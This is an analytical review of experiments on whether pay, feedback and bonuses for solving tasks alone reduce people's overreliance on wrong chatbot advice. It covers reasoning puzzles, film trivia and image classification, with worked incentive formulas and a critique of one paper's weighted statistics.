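The 7-point increase in the loss is uncertain because each person answered only one puzzle without the chatbot. The margin of error is roughly 10 points either way, so the loss may have stayed the same or even shrunk a little. Shaw and Nave also pooled all three of their experiments, which added many more unaided answers from people without pay or feedback. In that analysis, pay and feedback raised unaided accuracy by 18.1 points and accuracy under wrong advice by 14.4, so the loss still grew, but by less than 4 points.

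People overrode much more of the wrong advice but lost no less from it, partly because the chatbot's wrong answer was also the one people tend to reach by themselves. Someone who thinks of 24 days, asks the chatbot and gets the same answer counts as following its advice, but would have made the same mistake alone.

Suppose that half of the people who consult the chatbot copy its answer, the other half give the answer they would have given anyway, and everyone who gets a puzzle wrong gives the tempting answer. People would then override wrong advice 21 percent of the time if they had the control group's unaided accuracy, and 32 percent of the time if they had the paid group's. The actual figures were 20 and 42 percent, so about half of the increase could have come from people getting better at the puzzles rather than copying less. That improvement would also help explain why the paid group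 rejected less of the right advice, since more of them would have reached the right answer themselves.

The rest of the increase may reflect a real decline in copying. The accuracy figures in the table could obscure such a decline because they include people who never opened the chat, whom a wrong answer could not mislead. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, about 18 percent of their answers were correct without pay and feedback, compared with 37 percent with them. If these people would otherwise have matched their group's unaided accuracy, wrong advice lowered their accuracy by about 24 percentage points without pay and feedback and 27 with them. The drop with pay and feedback was no smaller in points, but it was a smaller share of the correct answers that group would otherwise have given, which suggests less copying.

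This comparison is less reliable than the one in the table because people chose when to ask for help. They may have asked about the puzzles they found hardest, and feedback may have changed when they asked. However, people who used the chatbot once or never got 44.7 percent right in the control group and 64.6 percent in the paid group, almost the same as everyone's unaided accuracy. The people who used it more were therefore probably not much worse at the puzzles.

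The paper's abstract describes accurate advice as amplifying the gains from incentives. The table doesn't support this, since pay and feedback added fewer points when the chatbot was right than when people worked alone. The chatbot had already given many people the answer, which left less room for improvement. With right and wrong advice combined, the control group scored 7 points higher with access to the chatbot than without it, while the paid group scored about 1 point lower. An assistant that is wrong half the time can still help people who get most of these puzzles wrong, but it is of little use to those who already do well.

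### Pay and feedback in one package

Participants in this experiment received either both pay and feedback or neither, so it can't show the separate effect of each. The two could affect reliance in quite different ways.

In the accept-or-solve rule, pay changes the stakes. When pay comes with feedback, someone who copies a wrong answer also learns that the chatbot makes mistakes. If this person overrides wrong advice on the next puzzle, the reason may be the 20 cents, a lower opinion of the chatbot, or both.

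The person from the first section expects to be right 80 percent of the time, thinks the chatbot is right 90 percent of the time, and wants 3 cents for the effort of solving a problem, so no bonus would get them to work alone. If a few failures lower their estimate of the chatbot's accuracy to 60 percent, solving the puzzle adds 20 percentage points to their expected chance of being right. At stakes of 22 cents, that is worth 4.4 cents, which is more than the 3 cents they want for the effort, so they should stop copying. If being right earned nothing and they had no other reason to care about it, they would keep copying. In this example, neither pay nor feedback would stop the copying alone, so the change can't be divided between them.

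Feedback can also affect how people approach the next puzzle. A person who confidently answers 24 and learns that this is wrong may trust their own answers less, which could make the chatbot more attractive. They may also realize that the obvious answer is a trap and look for one next time. Stupple, Pitchford and colleagues (2017), in *Slower is not always better*, used response times to study why people fail the original reflection test, and concluded that reluctance to make an effort plays only a limited role. If many people fail because they don't suspect anything is wrong, a warning after the first mistake could help them more than a bonus.

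The size of the improvement in unaided accuracy also suggests that the feedback contributed. In Nairobi, raising the bonus from $1.30 to $130 increased reflection test scores by 10 points, so it would be surprising if about 22 cents alone had produced the 22-point gain in Shaw and Nave's study. The comparison is loose because the students in Nairobi all had some bonus, while Shaw and Nave's control group had none.

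Adding two groups to the experiment, one that gets only pay and one that gets only feedback, would separate the effects of pay and feedback. The published results average over all the puzzles, but the existing data also allow a crude test using only the first one. Nobody had received any feedback when they answered it, so a difference between the groups would come from pay, or from knowing that feedback was coming. But fewer than 60 people in each group would have consulted the chatbot on that puzzle and received a wrong answer, so the test could detect only a large difference.

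People who know the experiment only second-hand could easily mistake it for a test of pay alone. The paper clearly labels the treatment "Incentives + Feedback", but in The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on "Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial"* (2026), Shaw describes paying people more for every correct answer and does not mention the feedback.

### Feedback without a change in pay

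Feedback can change how much people rely on a chatbot even when pay stays the same. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave students two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. The students then discussed five of the questions with a chatbot that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. The chatbot argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations, depending on the group, and always disagreed with the student in the fifth.

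In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with the chatbot. When the chatbot was always wrong, the share of disagreements in which students accepted its answer fell from 56 percent in the first conversation to 35 percent in the fourth. When it was right half the time, like Shaw and Nave's chatbot, the share fell from 77 to 54 percent. When it was always right, the share rose from 80 to 95 percent.

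The second experiment was the same but without feedback, and a chatbot's record made no difference to how persuasive it was. Across the experiments, people without feedback adopted the answer of a consistently wrong chatbot 48 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for one that was consistently right. People with feedback adopted the wrong chatbot's answer 21 percent of the time and the right chatbot's answer 67 percent of the time.

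Feedback alone might therefore account for much of the drop in overreliance that Shaw and Nave found, though pay may also have had an effect. The tasks also differ, because Jones and colleagues' students could not check a claim about physics as easily as someone can check the answer to the lily pad puzzle.

Jones and colleagues also found that feedback has limits. For the fifth question, they gave each student one that the student had felt unsure about. Students whose chatbot had been wrong four times in a row still adopted its answer 61 percent of the time. They had noticed its poor record, since they rated it as wrong much more often than the other groups rated theirs. The researchers suggest that a fluent argument can distract people from the track record of its source.

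### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave call what they observed cognitive surrender, which means adopting an AI's answer as one's own with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, where a person delegates part of a task but stays in charge of the reasoning, as when using a calculator. Psychologists often divide thinking into fast intuition (System 1) and slow deliberation (System 2). Cognitive surrender is part of Shaw and Nave's larger theory, which adds AI as a System 3 that operates outside the brain and can take over from both.

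The term has spread quickly. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students who used generative AI spent less time on math problems and retained less knowledge, and interprets this as large-scale surrender. It points out that calculators and spreadsheets made people more efficient at narrow mathematical tasks without a similar loss. But students who wanted to finish their homework sooner would show the same pattern, whatever they thought of the AI.

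The puzzle experiments don't measure scrutiny directly either. When people consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, Shaw and Nave counted following its answer as surrender and overriding it with the correct answer as offloading. Across the three experiments, 73 percent of these cases were surrender and 20 percent were offloading. In the other 7 percent, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. With pay and feedback, surrender fell to 58 percent and offloading rose to 37 percent.

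These labels depend more on the result than on how people reached it. People count as having surrendered even if they work on a puzzle for two minutes, make a mistake and agree with the chatbot. If they glance at the chatbot's answer, ignore it and solve the puzzle alone, they count as having offloaded, although they delegated nothing.

Surrender also partly fits both the effort-based and belief-based accounts. Shaw and Nave write that it involves more than saving effort, because people treat fluent and confident answers as authoritative. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) similarly argues that people defer to chatbots that display their reasoning step by step because they see the machine as authoritative and superior. This explanation is close to the belief-based account. But Shaw and Nave also list a wish for cognitive ease among the likely causes, which fits the effort-based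 account.

Their data on individual differences give some support to both. When the chatbot was wrong, the odds of surrendering rather than offloading were over four times as high for each standard deviation of trust in AI, and less than half as high for people who enjoy effortful thinking. But participants filled in the trust questionnaire after the puzzles, so their answers may partly reflect how they had just used the chatbot. People who did better on a short intelligence test were also less likely to surrender, perhaps because they could see that the answer was wrong.

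### Can feedback tell surrender from deference?

Shaw and Nave argue that their third experiment helps distinguish surrender from ordinary deference to a source that seems reliable. If people follow the chatbot because they think it is accurate, feedback that exposes its mistakes should make them follow it less. If they still follow it, something other than its apparent accuracy must explain why.

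The experiment can't serve as this test, though the idea is reasonable. With pay and feedback, people followed wrong advice much less often, as they would if they had been deferring to a source they thought was accurate. But Shaw and Nave also expected surrender to decline, because they thought pay and feedback would get people to deliberate. Both explanations predict the decline, so it doesn't favor either one.

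The reliance that remained is also weak evidence of surrender, because participants had little chance to learn how often the chatbot was wrong. Someone who consulted it on all six puzzles had seen it fail, on average, only slightly more than once before each decision, and people who consulted it less often had seen fewer failures. Someone who has used ChatGPT successfully for two years could reasonably dismiss one mistake as bad luck. A better test would keep pay constant, show people many more errors, and ask them throughout how accurate they think the chatbot is. If they said it was right half the time, believed they could do better alone, and still copied it, they would not be copying it because they thought it more accurate, though they might be doing so to save effort.

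Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026), in *Before You Think*, regard cognitive surrender as a new name for epistemic deference, the familiar practice of accepting a judgment from someone who seems to know better, as when a patient accepts a doctor's diagnosis without understanding the reasoning. They predict that a confident human adviser giving the same answers would produce much the same results as the chatbot. They also think the theory contradicts itself by treating AI as a third system of the mind, since people can surrender only to something outside themselves. They promote a rival theory in which AI shapes what people think about before they start to reason, but these objections do not depend on it.

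Jones and colleagues provide a partial test of the prediction about human advisers. In their fourth experiment, which included feedback, people adopted chatbots' answers 83 percent of the time and human advisers' answers 65 percent of the time. A good record also helped the chatbots more than it helped the humans. However, the human advisers were other participants, who may have argued less well than a chatbot. A doctor or a physics teacher might have been more persuasive.

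No direct replication of the experiment with pay and feedback seems to have appeared. The harm from wrong advice is better supported, because Shaw and Nave had already found it in their first experiment, a laboratory study of 359 people. Those without a chatbot got 45.8 percent of the puzzles right, while those with one got 31.5 percent right when it was wrong. Access to the chatbot also raised average confidence in answers from 65 to 77 percent, although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

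## Pay and penalties when wrong answers can be declined

People who doubt a chatbot's answer don't always have a better one, and outside the laboratory they can often say that they don't know. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro gave people wrong AI answers to questions about films and let them decline any question. They measured how often people declined, which Shaw and Nave did not do when they combined pay with feedback on reasoning puzzles. They also tested what happened when people earned money for right answers and lost it for wrong ones.

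The monetary incentives did little to restore "I don't know" answers, but they did help people answer correctly more often when the AI was wrong. In two of the three experiments, they clearly reduced the harm from wrong advice.

### When it pays to decline

*Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) models how people, such as witnesses, decide whether to answer a question or say that they don't remember. In the model, a person thinks of the best answer they can, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that likelihood is above a threshold. The threshold depends on the reward for right answers and the penalty for wrong ones.

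In the notation of the accept-or-solve rule, a right answer earns γ and a wrong one costs β. If P is the chance that the answer is right, giving it is worth P·γ − (1 − P)·β on average, while declining is worth nothing. Answering therefore pays when

P > β/(γ + β)

If the reward and the penalty are equal, the threshold is 50 percent. If the penalty is ten times the reward, it is 91 percent. Without a penalty it is zero, so even a wild guess is better than declining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) says that most tests of language models have no penalty and give no credit for "I don't know", so they reward models for guessing. It proposes telling the model the threshold and setting the penalty to match. With a threshold of 90 percent, for example, a wrong answer would lose nine points and a right answer would earn one.

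People respond to such penalties. Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general knowledge questions, such as who was the first emperor of Rome. The students answered every question and rated their confidence, then took the same test again with the option of skipping questions. For some students, a mistake on the second test cost as much as a right answer earned, so it was best to answer only when at least 50 percent confident. For the others, a mistake cost ten times as much, which raised the best threshold to 91 percent. The students' choices fit thresholds of about 61 and 84 percent, so they adjusted in the right direction, but not far enough.

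The harsher penalty raised the accuracy of the answers students chose to give from about 81 to 89 percent. But students also withheld some right answers, so the share of all questions they got right fell from about 45 to 39 percent.

### Six film questions and an AI that gets them wrong

Marcoccia and colleagues asked about visual details in films, such as Agatha's hairstyle in *The Grand Budapest Hotel* and the color of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Little online text describes such details, so a language model is likely to make up an answer. The researchers recorded three answers to each question from the model Step 3.5 Flash, whose name participants never saw. When the question was which animal decorates the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, the recorded answers were a boar, a crocodile and a wolf. The expected answer was a sea monster or a griffin.

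Participants who received advice saw one of the three recorded answers, chosen at random. Only two of the 18 recorded answers match answers the researchers accepted as correct: a green turtle and, on a generous reading, a white soccer uniform. Someone who copied every suggestion would therefore get 6 to 11 percent of the questions right on average.

Two preliminary studies, with 314 and 310 people, offered no pay for accuracy. Access to the AI cut the share of questions people declined from 36 to 6 percent in the first study and from 44 to 3 percent in the second. The first study used the live model, which failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers switched to recorded answers to rule out those failures as an explanation.

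Studies 2 to 4 added pay. The researchers recruited US residents through Prolific and randomly assigned them to answer with or without the AI, and for flat pay or an accuracy incentive. Everyone got £0.30 for taking part. With the incentive, a right answer earned 10 cents, a wrong one cost 10 cents, and declining cost nothing. Leaving the box blank or typing nonsense counted as declining, while a hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

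The studies differed in how participants learned about the pay and how they got the advice:

- In Study 2, with 812 people, the researchers explained the pay once, before the task. Participants could click to see the AI's answer, and they rated their confidence after each question.
- In Study 3, with 843 people, a reminder of the pay appeared with every question, in case people in Study 2 had forgotten it. The researchers also dropped the confidence ratings, which might have encouraged guessing.
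- In Study 4, with 853 people, the AI's answer appeared beside each question without a click, much as a search engine displays an AI summary that nobody requested.

These are the results, in percent of questions, with the loss from wrong advice in percentage points:

| Study and pay | Right, no AI | Right, with AI | Loss from wrong advice | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
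| Study 2, flat pay | 28 | 10 | 18 | 17 | 1 |
| Study 2, incentive | 33 | 17 | 16 | 21 | 2 |
| Study 3, flat pay | 28 | 11 | 17 | 32 | 2 |
| Study 3, incentive | 27 | 16 | 11 | 41 | 8 |
| Study 4, flat pay | 27 | 7 | 20 | 35 | 1 |
| Study 4, incentive | 27 | 14 | 13 | 39 | 7 |

### More right answers despite the advice

In Studies 3 and 4, the incentive reduced the loss from wrong advice by more than a third. Unaided accuracy stayed at about 27 percent, so the loss shrank by as much as accuracy with the AI improved. In Study 2, accuracy with the AI rose by 7 points, but unaided accuracy rose by nearly 6, so the loss hardly changed.

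The reasoning puzzles gave a different result because people can do better on them by thinking harder, with or without advice. Thinking harder doesn't help people answer questions about a film they haven't seen, such as what color a turtle in it was.

The reductions were statistically significant in Studies 3 and 4 (p = .026 and p = .011) but not in Study 2. The simple average of the three reductions is about 5 points, with a margin of error of about 3. Marcoccia and colleagues had preregistered predictions only about declining, so their analyses of accuracy are exploratory. The result is more credible than most exploratory findings because it appeared in Study 3 and again in Study 4, with new participants.

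The incentive helped mainly with questions that people could have answered correctly alone. Per 100 questions in Study 4 on flat pay, people without the AI got 27 right and 38 wrong, and declined 35. People with it got 7 right and 92 wrong, and declined 1. The AI therefore added 54 wrong answers, 20 in place of right answers and 34 in place of "I don't know". With the incentive, it added 45 wrong answers, 13 in place of right answers and 32 in place of "I don't know". Of the reduction of 9, 7 came from wrong answers given in place of right ones.

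This makes sense under the accept-or-solve rule. Someone who remembers the uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* as red and white can compare that answer with the AI's, and pay gives them a reason to think about which is more likely to be right. People who have never seen the film can only accept the AI's answer or give none.

### Fewer requests for advice

When people had to click for advice, the incentive made them request it less often. In Study 2, they requested advice on an average of 4.93 of the six questions with the incentive and 5.44 without it. In Study 3, the averages were 4.53 and 5.27.

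The drop in requests for advice accounts for only part of the improvement. If people who didn't ask for advice were right as often as people who had no AI, the drop in Study 3 would have raised accuracy by about 2 points, but accuracy rose by more than 5. Some people must have read the advice and overridden it, or skipped it mainly on questions they knew. In Study 4 nobody could skip the advice, and the incentive still doubled accuracy, from 7 to 14 percent, so people evidently overrode advice they had been shown.

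By contrast, people on flat pay in Study 4 did about as well as someone who copied every suggestion. They didn't ignore the advice, even though they hadn't asked for it.

The incentive may also have led people to consult other sources, but the researchers did not record whether it did. Another chatbot could have helped a lot. When Marcoccia and colleagues tested newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, all three failed on the car that a character drives in an Italian comedy, but they often got the other questions right. However, people without the AI could also go online, and in Studies 3 and 4 they did no better with the same incentive than without it. Outside checking is therefore a good explanation only if people were more likely to look something up after seeing a doubtful answer.

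The studies also can't show whether the incentive made people better at judging advice or just more likely to reject it. Almost none of the advice was right, so someone who stubbornly rejected all of it would have looked the same as someone who considered it carefully.

### The failed prediction about declining

Marcoccia and colleagues expected the incentive to make people decline more often, with a smaller increase when they had the AI. None of the three studies clearly supported this. Without the AI, the incentive raised the rate of declining by 4 to 9 points, and only the largest increase, in Study 3, was statistically significant. With the AI, the incentive made almost no difference in Study 2 but raised the rate by about 6 points in Studies 3 and 4, and both increases were significant.

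The researchers conclude that pay and the AI affected how often people declined questions largely independently of each other. That is true in percentage points, but people with the AI hardly ever declined on flat pay, so even a small increase was a large relative change. In Study 3, the incentive multiplied the odds of declining by nearly 5 with the AI and by about 1.5 without it. In relative terms, then, pay had a larger effect on people with the AI, the reverse of the prediction. Even with the incentive, though, they declined at most 8 percent of questions, while people without the AI declined at least 21 percent.

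The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that the incentives "barely helped". That fairly describes their effect on declining but understates their effect on accuracy. The article also compares the paid groups with a 44 percent rate of declining from a preliminary study that did not pay for accuracy.

A desire to save effort doesn't easily explain why "I don't know" answers disappeared, because leaving a box blank takes the least work. In Studies 2 and 3, people had to click for the advice, read it and type an answer, yet those on flat pay asked for it on more than five of the six questions. Some may have felt that a survey expects answers, but people without the AI took the same survey and declined far more often. Saving effort can still explain why people didn't check the AI's answer before using it.

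### Why a confident person won't decline

The confidence ratings in Study 2 suggest a better explanation. On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the AI averaged 29.6 on flat pay and 37.7 with the incentive, while people with the AI averaged 75.9 on flat pay and 73.5 with the incentive. The incentive made no clear difference to the confidence of people with the AI. They were far surer of their answers than people without it, but were right much less often.

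Suppose someone with the AI and the incentive really believed that an answer had a 73.5 percent chance of being right. They would expect giving it to earn them 4.7 cents on average, which is 7.35 cents in winnings minus 2.65 cents in losses. Declining would earn nothing, so a person who wanted to earn as much as possible would answer.

These people got 17.3 percent of the questions right and 80.9 percent wrong, and declined the other 1.8 percent. Under the payment rule, they lost an average of 6.4 cents per question, or about 38 cents over the six questions, which is roughly what they earned for taking part. They would have been better off leaving every box blank. People without the AI lost only about 1.2 cents per question.

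Larger stakes would not correct this mistake. If a right answer earned $100 and a wrong one cost $100, the same person would expect to gain $47 by answering. When the reward and the penalty are equal, anyone who feels more than 50 percent sure expects to gain by answering, and raising both amounts equally makes answering look more attractive.

Koriat and Goldsmith observed this problem in an experiment without any AI. They gave 30 students a test that included deceptive questions, which bring a wrong answer to mind and make it feel right. Many people, for example, confidently name Sydney as the capital of Australia. The penalty for a wrong answer equaled the reward for a right one, so students needed at least half of the answers they gave to be right to break even. Of the answers they chose to give, 75 percent were right on ordinary questions but only 21 percent on deceptive ones. The students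 followed their confidence on both kinds of question, but on the deceptive ones it was almost unrelated to whether they were right.

An experimenter could make confident people decline by raising the penalty while keeping the reward fixed. For someone who is 73.5 percent sure, the penalty would have to be about 2.8 times the reward, such as 28 cents for a mistake and 10 cents for a right answer. The Clemson trial, *Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, varies only the penalty, but its highest penalty is just 1.5 times the reward. If people could decline under that rule, they should still answer whenever they were more than 60 percent sure. A much harsher penalty would also lead people to decline when they were right, as it did in Haifa.

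### Lower standards or higher confidence

Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent answer lowers the threshold at which people decide they know enough to respond. They connect this with what they call epistemia, the tendency to accept an AI's output because it sounds plausible, without verifying it.

But the threshold may not have moved at all. In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, people decline less if they lower their threshold or become more confident. In Study 2, confidence more than doubled on flat pay, which could by itself explain the fall in declining. The students in Haifa used similar thresholds for ordinary and deceptive questions, 68 and 63 percent, even though their confidence predicted accuracy well on the ordinary questions and hardly at all on the deceptive ones.

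A penalty for mistakes should make people more careful if the AI has made them careless about when to answer, but an equal reward and penalty will only encourage them to answer if the AI has convinced them that they are right. Study 2 recorded a confidence rating and a decision to answer or decline for every question, so the researchers could estimate each group's threshold for answering, as Koriat and Goldsmith did. They have not reported such an analysis.

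The confidence ratings call for some caution because people earned nothing for rating honestly, and a 74 on the slider may not mean a 74 percent chance. People who had the incentive but no AI declined only 21 percent of questions although their average rating was 38, so they probably answered many questions they expected to get wrong. Perhaps they enjoyed guessing and didn't mind risking 10 cents.

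Some people also had doubts, even though the average was 73.5. Pay could have influenced them, and probably did, since some people overrode the advice and a few declined. With more money at stake, more of them might have looked for evidence and lost confidence in the AI's answer. The incentive in these studies was too small to test that, because the difference between getting all six questions right and all six wrong was only $1.20. Someone who got them all wrong would have owed 60 cents, more than the payment for taking part, so some people may have doubted that they would really have to pay.

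### Was it unreasonable to trust the AI?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that participants can't have declined less often because they were sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, since its advice was nearly always wrong. But participants didn't know how unreliable the tool was. They didn't know which model they were using, and the paper describes no feedback on their answers. They did know how chatbots had performed for them before, and newer chatbots often got these same questions right, so trusting this one may have been reasonable.

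The right answers that people gave up are better evidence of poor judgment. Studies of advice from other people usually find that recipients give it too little weight, moving their own answers only about a third of the way toward it. But in Study 2, among participants on flat pay, those without the AI got 28 percent of the questions right and those with it got 10 percent, so many participants must have abandoned answers they knew or could have guessed. Some of the advice also contained clues that it was unreliable. One recorded answer about the Italian comedy named the wrong lead actress, which anyone who remembered the film could have noticed.

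Six questions about films are also a narrow basis for conclusions about advice in general. Marcoccia and colleagues see no reason for the effect to depend on the subject, but they acknowledge that nobody has tested whether people stop declining to the same degree when the AI is usually right. If they do, they may benefit. With an AI that was right on four questions in five, a person who copied every answer would have earned an average of 6 cents per question under the same rule, compared with nothing for a person who always declined.

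## Bonuses for solving the task without the AI

In all the experiments so far, a right answer earned the same amount whether people worked it out or copied it. Holstein and colleagues paid extra for right answers that people gave after choosing to solve the task themselves. People who could earn this bonus accepted the AI's answer much less often. But many of them chose to solve the task themselves and then gave the AI's answer.

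### Paying for the effort

One good reason to try something other than a larger reward for accuracy is that a person's effort adds less as an AI improves, so it takes more money to make the effort worthwhile. For the 1-cent check in the first section, the stakes had to pass about 29 cents when the AI was right 90 percent of the time. At 99 percent, they would have to pass about $2.50, and at 99.9 percent about $25. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, a theoretical paper, argues that under any scheme that bases pay only on observed accuracy, the payments needed to keep people working grow without limit as the AI gets better.

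Holstein and colleagues add a bonus, θ (theta), to the accept-or-solve rule. People receive it only if they choose to solve the task and get it right. Solving is then worth P_H·(γ + θ) − (1 − P_H)·β − λ, while accepting is worth the same as before. A person should now accept the AI's answer when

P_AI ≥ P_H + (θ·P_H − λ)/(γ + β)

Here θ·P_H is the bonus a person can expect on average, and λ is the cost of the effort. When the two are equal, at θ = λ/P_H, the fraction is zero and the person does best by choosing whichever answer is more likely to be right. Someone who is right 80 percent of the time and wants 3 cents for the effort needs a bonus of 3.75 cents, because earning it on four tasks in five averages 3 cents a task.

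This bonus removes the incentive to accept the AI's answer no matter how low the stakes are, which a larger reward for accuracy can't do. But a bonus that is too large creates an incentive to reject the AI's answer. The table shows the lowest probability of the AI being right at which the same person accepts its answer.

| Bonus for solving correctly | Bar that P_AI must reach, stakes of 10 cents | Bar that P_AI must reach, stakes of 50 cents |
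|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.74 |
| 3.75 cents | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 6 cents | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| 10 cents | 1.30 | 0.90 |

No AI can reach a bar of 1.30, so with a 10-cent bonus and 10-cent stakes, this person would work alone even if the AI never made a mistake. The correct bonus is hard to set because, as Holstein and colleagues acknowledge, effort and ability are difficult to observe and vary between people and tasks.

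The bonus is also a poor test of why people overrely. Someone who expects the AI to be right 90 percent of the time and themselves 80 percent wouldn't work alone for any accuracy reward. But with 10 cents at stake, a bonus of more than 5 cents for solving the task would persuade them to work alone, even though they expect to make more mistakes. A drop in acceptance therefore doesn't establish that people had been saving effort, since they may have ignored advice they believed in to earn the bonus.

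### Thirty distorted images in five minutes

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 US residents through Prolific and gave each of them five minutes to sort up to 30 images into 16 categories. Visual noise distorted the images, which made some of them hard to recognize. The AI was an image-recognition model that the researchers had trained on other images with the same kind of distortion. They selected the 30 images so that it was right on half of them:

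- On ten images, the AI was right, but people tend to find the image hard.
- On ten images, the AI was wrong, but people tend to find the image easy.
- On the other ten, people and the AI tend to do about equally well or equally badly.

The researchers judged how hard an image was for people by how much six earlier annotators had disagreed about it.

Participants saw each image with the AI's label and a confidence rating, from very low to very high. They then chose to follow the AI or classify the image themselves. If they chose to classify it, a second screen listed the 16 categories without the AI's label, which they had just seen.

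Sixty people worked under each of three pay schemes:

- **No bonus:** 6 pence for each right answer.
- **Any-image bonus:** 3 pence for each right answer, plus 3 pence if the person had chosen to solve the image.
- **Low-confidence bonus:** 3 pence for each right answer, plus 6 pence if the person had chosen to solve the image and the AI's confidence in its label was low or very low.

Everyone also received £1 for taking part and could earn up to £1.80 more for accuracy. To keep this maximum the same under each scheme, the researchers halved the basic reward in the two bonus groups. The any-image bonus doubled this halved reward for a right answer if the person had chosen to solve the task without the AI, and the low-confidence bonus tripled it where it applied.

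### Fewer acceptances and similar accuracy

People accepted the AI's answer on 50.5 percent of images without a bonus, 13.0 percent with the any-image bonus and 19.9 percent with the low-confidence bonus. Accuracy changed much less, from 64.3 percent without a bonus to 63.2 percent with the any-image bonus and 65.3 percent with the low-confidence bonus. Holstein and colleagues report that both differences in accuracy are statistically significant and conclude that the any-image bonus harmed performance and the low-confidence bonus improved it.

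They also report the results for each type of image:

| Images | Measure | No bonus | Any-image bonus | Low-confidence bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI does better | Accepted | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| AI does better | Answered correctly | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
| People do better | Accepted | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| People do better | Answered correctly | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| About equal | Accepted | 48.5% | 17.7% | 32.4% |
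| About equal | Answered correctly | 61.3% | 60.1% | 59.9% |

People without a bonus were already quite good at deciding when to accept the AI's answers. They accepted 73 percent on the images where the AI did better and was always right, but only 22 percent on the images where people did better and the AI was always wrong. The confidence ratings probably helped. Judging by which button people pressed, the bonuses made them less selective. The gap between the two acceptance rates shrank from 51 percentage points without a bonus to 39 with the low-confidence bonus and 14 with the any-image bonus.

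The any-image bonus was more generous than the researchers intended. They set it at 3 pence so that someone who solved every image would earn as much as someone who accepted every answer. They assumed solving an image would take 20 seconds, leaving time for only 15 of the 30. But people with this bonus got through an average of 27 images and chose to solve about four in five of them, so solving one can't have taken much more than 14 seconds on average. At that pace, someone who solved everything and got half right would earn about 64 pence, compared with 45 pence for accepting all 30 answers.

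Within the low-confidence bonus group, people accepted 10.1 percent of the AI's answers when the bonus was available and 45.2 percent when it wasn't. Holstein and colleagues attribute this gap to the bonus. But the bonus was available only when the AI's confidence in its answer was low, which is a good reason to reject the answer even without extra pay. The paper does not report how often the no-bonus group accepted answers on the same two sets of images, which we would need to know to isolate the effect of the bonus.

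### Sixty people who counted as thousands

The claim that accuracy changed depends on a statistical test that appears to be wrong. The paper reports Cohen's d and t for each comparison. Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individuals vary. The t statistic compares that difference with the expected random error. With groups of this size, a t above about 2 usually counts as statistically significant.

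The two statistics have to agree. As Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, explains, each can be calculated from the other if we know how many people were in each group:

t = d / √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)

The table compares each bonus group with the no-bonus group. With 60 people in each group, t should be about 5.5 times d.

| Comparison with no bonus | d | t in the paper | t with 60 people per group |
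|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, any-image bonus | −0.10 | −6.0 | −0.6 |
| Accuracy, low-confidence bonus | 0.09 | 5.0 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy where people do better, low-confidence bonus | 0.25 | 9.7 | 1.4 |
| Acceptance, any-image bonus | −1.59 | −133.5 | −8.7 |
| Acceptance, low-confidence bonus | −1.34 | −97.1 | −7.3 |
| Acceptance where people do better, any-image bonus | −0.27 | −13.1 | −1.5 |
| Acceptance where people do better, low-confidence bonus | −0.45 | −20.3 | −2.4 |

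The published t for the low-confidence bonus's effect on accuracy would make sense with about 6,700 people in each group. The way Holstein and colleagues weighted their data probably explains this number. Some people finished fewer images than others, which makes their scores less reliable, so the researchers gave each person a weight of

w = n / (p(1 − p))

where n is the number of images the person finished and p is the share they got right, or the share they accepted when the analysis was about acceptance. Someone who finished 25 images and got 64 percent right has a weight of about 108. Sixty people like this have a total weight of about 6,500, which is close to the number that the published statistics imply.

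A program that treats the total weight as the number of people will produce values of t that are far too large. This is an easy mistake to make. According to the documentation for statsmodels, a Python statistics package, its weighted t-test assumes that the weights add up to the sample size. The CBU statistics Wiki's *Computing and comparing weighted group means* gives similar advice for another program and shows how to rescale the weights before running the test. This explanation is an inference, since Holstein and colleagues do not say which software they used or mention rescaling, but it fits the numbers well.

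A simpler check also suggests that the change in overall accuracy is not significant. The no-bonus group gave about 1,500 answers and the low-confidence bonus group about 1,400. Even if we treat every answer as independent, which overstates the precision because each person gave many answers, the one-point difference in accuracy has a t of about 0.6. If we count people instead, the 95 percent interval runs from roughly 3 points worse to 5 points better, so the bonus may have helped, hurt or had no effect.

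The gain of about 7 points on images where people do better than the AI is more promising, and Holstein and colleagues call the results by image type their core empirical contribution. But the interval for this gain runs from about 3 points worse to 18 points better, so a larger experiment is needed to test it.

### Weights that distort the averages

The weights also affect the averages. The formula gives the most weight to people who almost always or almost never accept the AI's answer, because p(1 − p) is then close to zero. If one person accepts 1 of 20 answers and another accepts 10 of 20, their plain average is 27.5 percent. But the first person's weight is about 421 and the second's is 80, so the weighted average is only 12 percent. The formula would give infinite weight to people who never or always accepted, so Holstein and colleagues gave them 125 percent of the largest weight in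 their group. They then trimmed the most extreme weights, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

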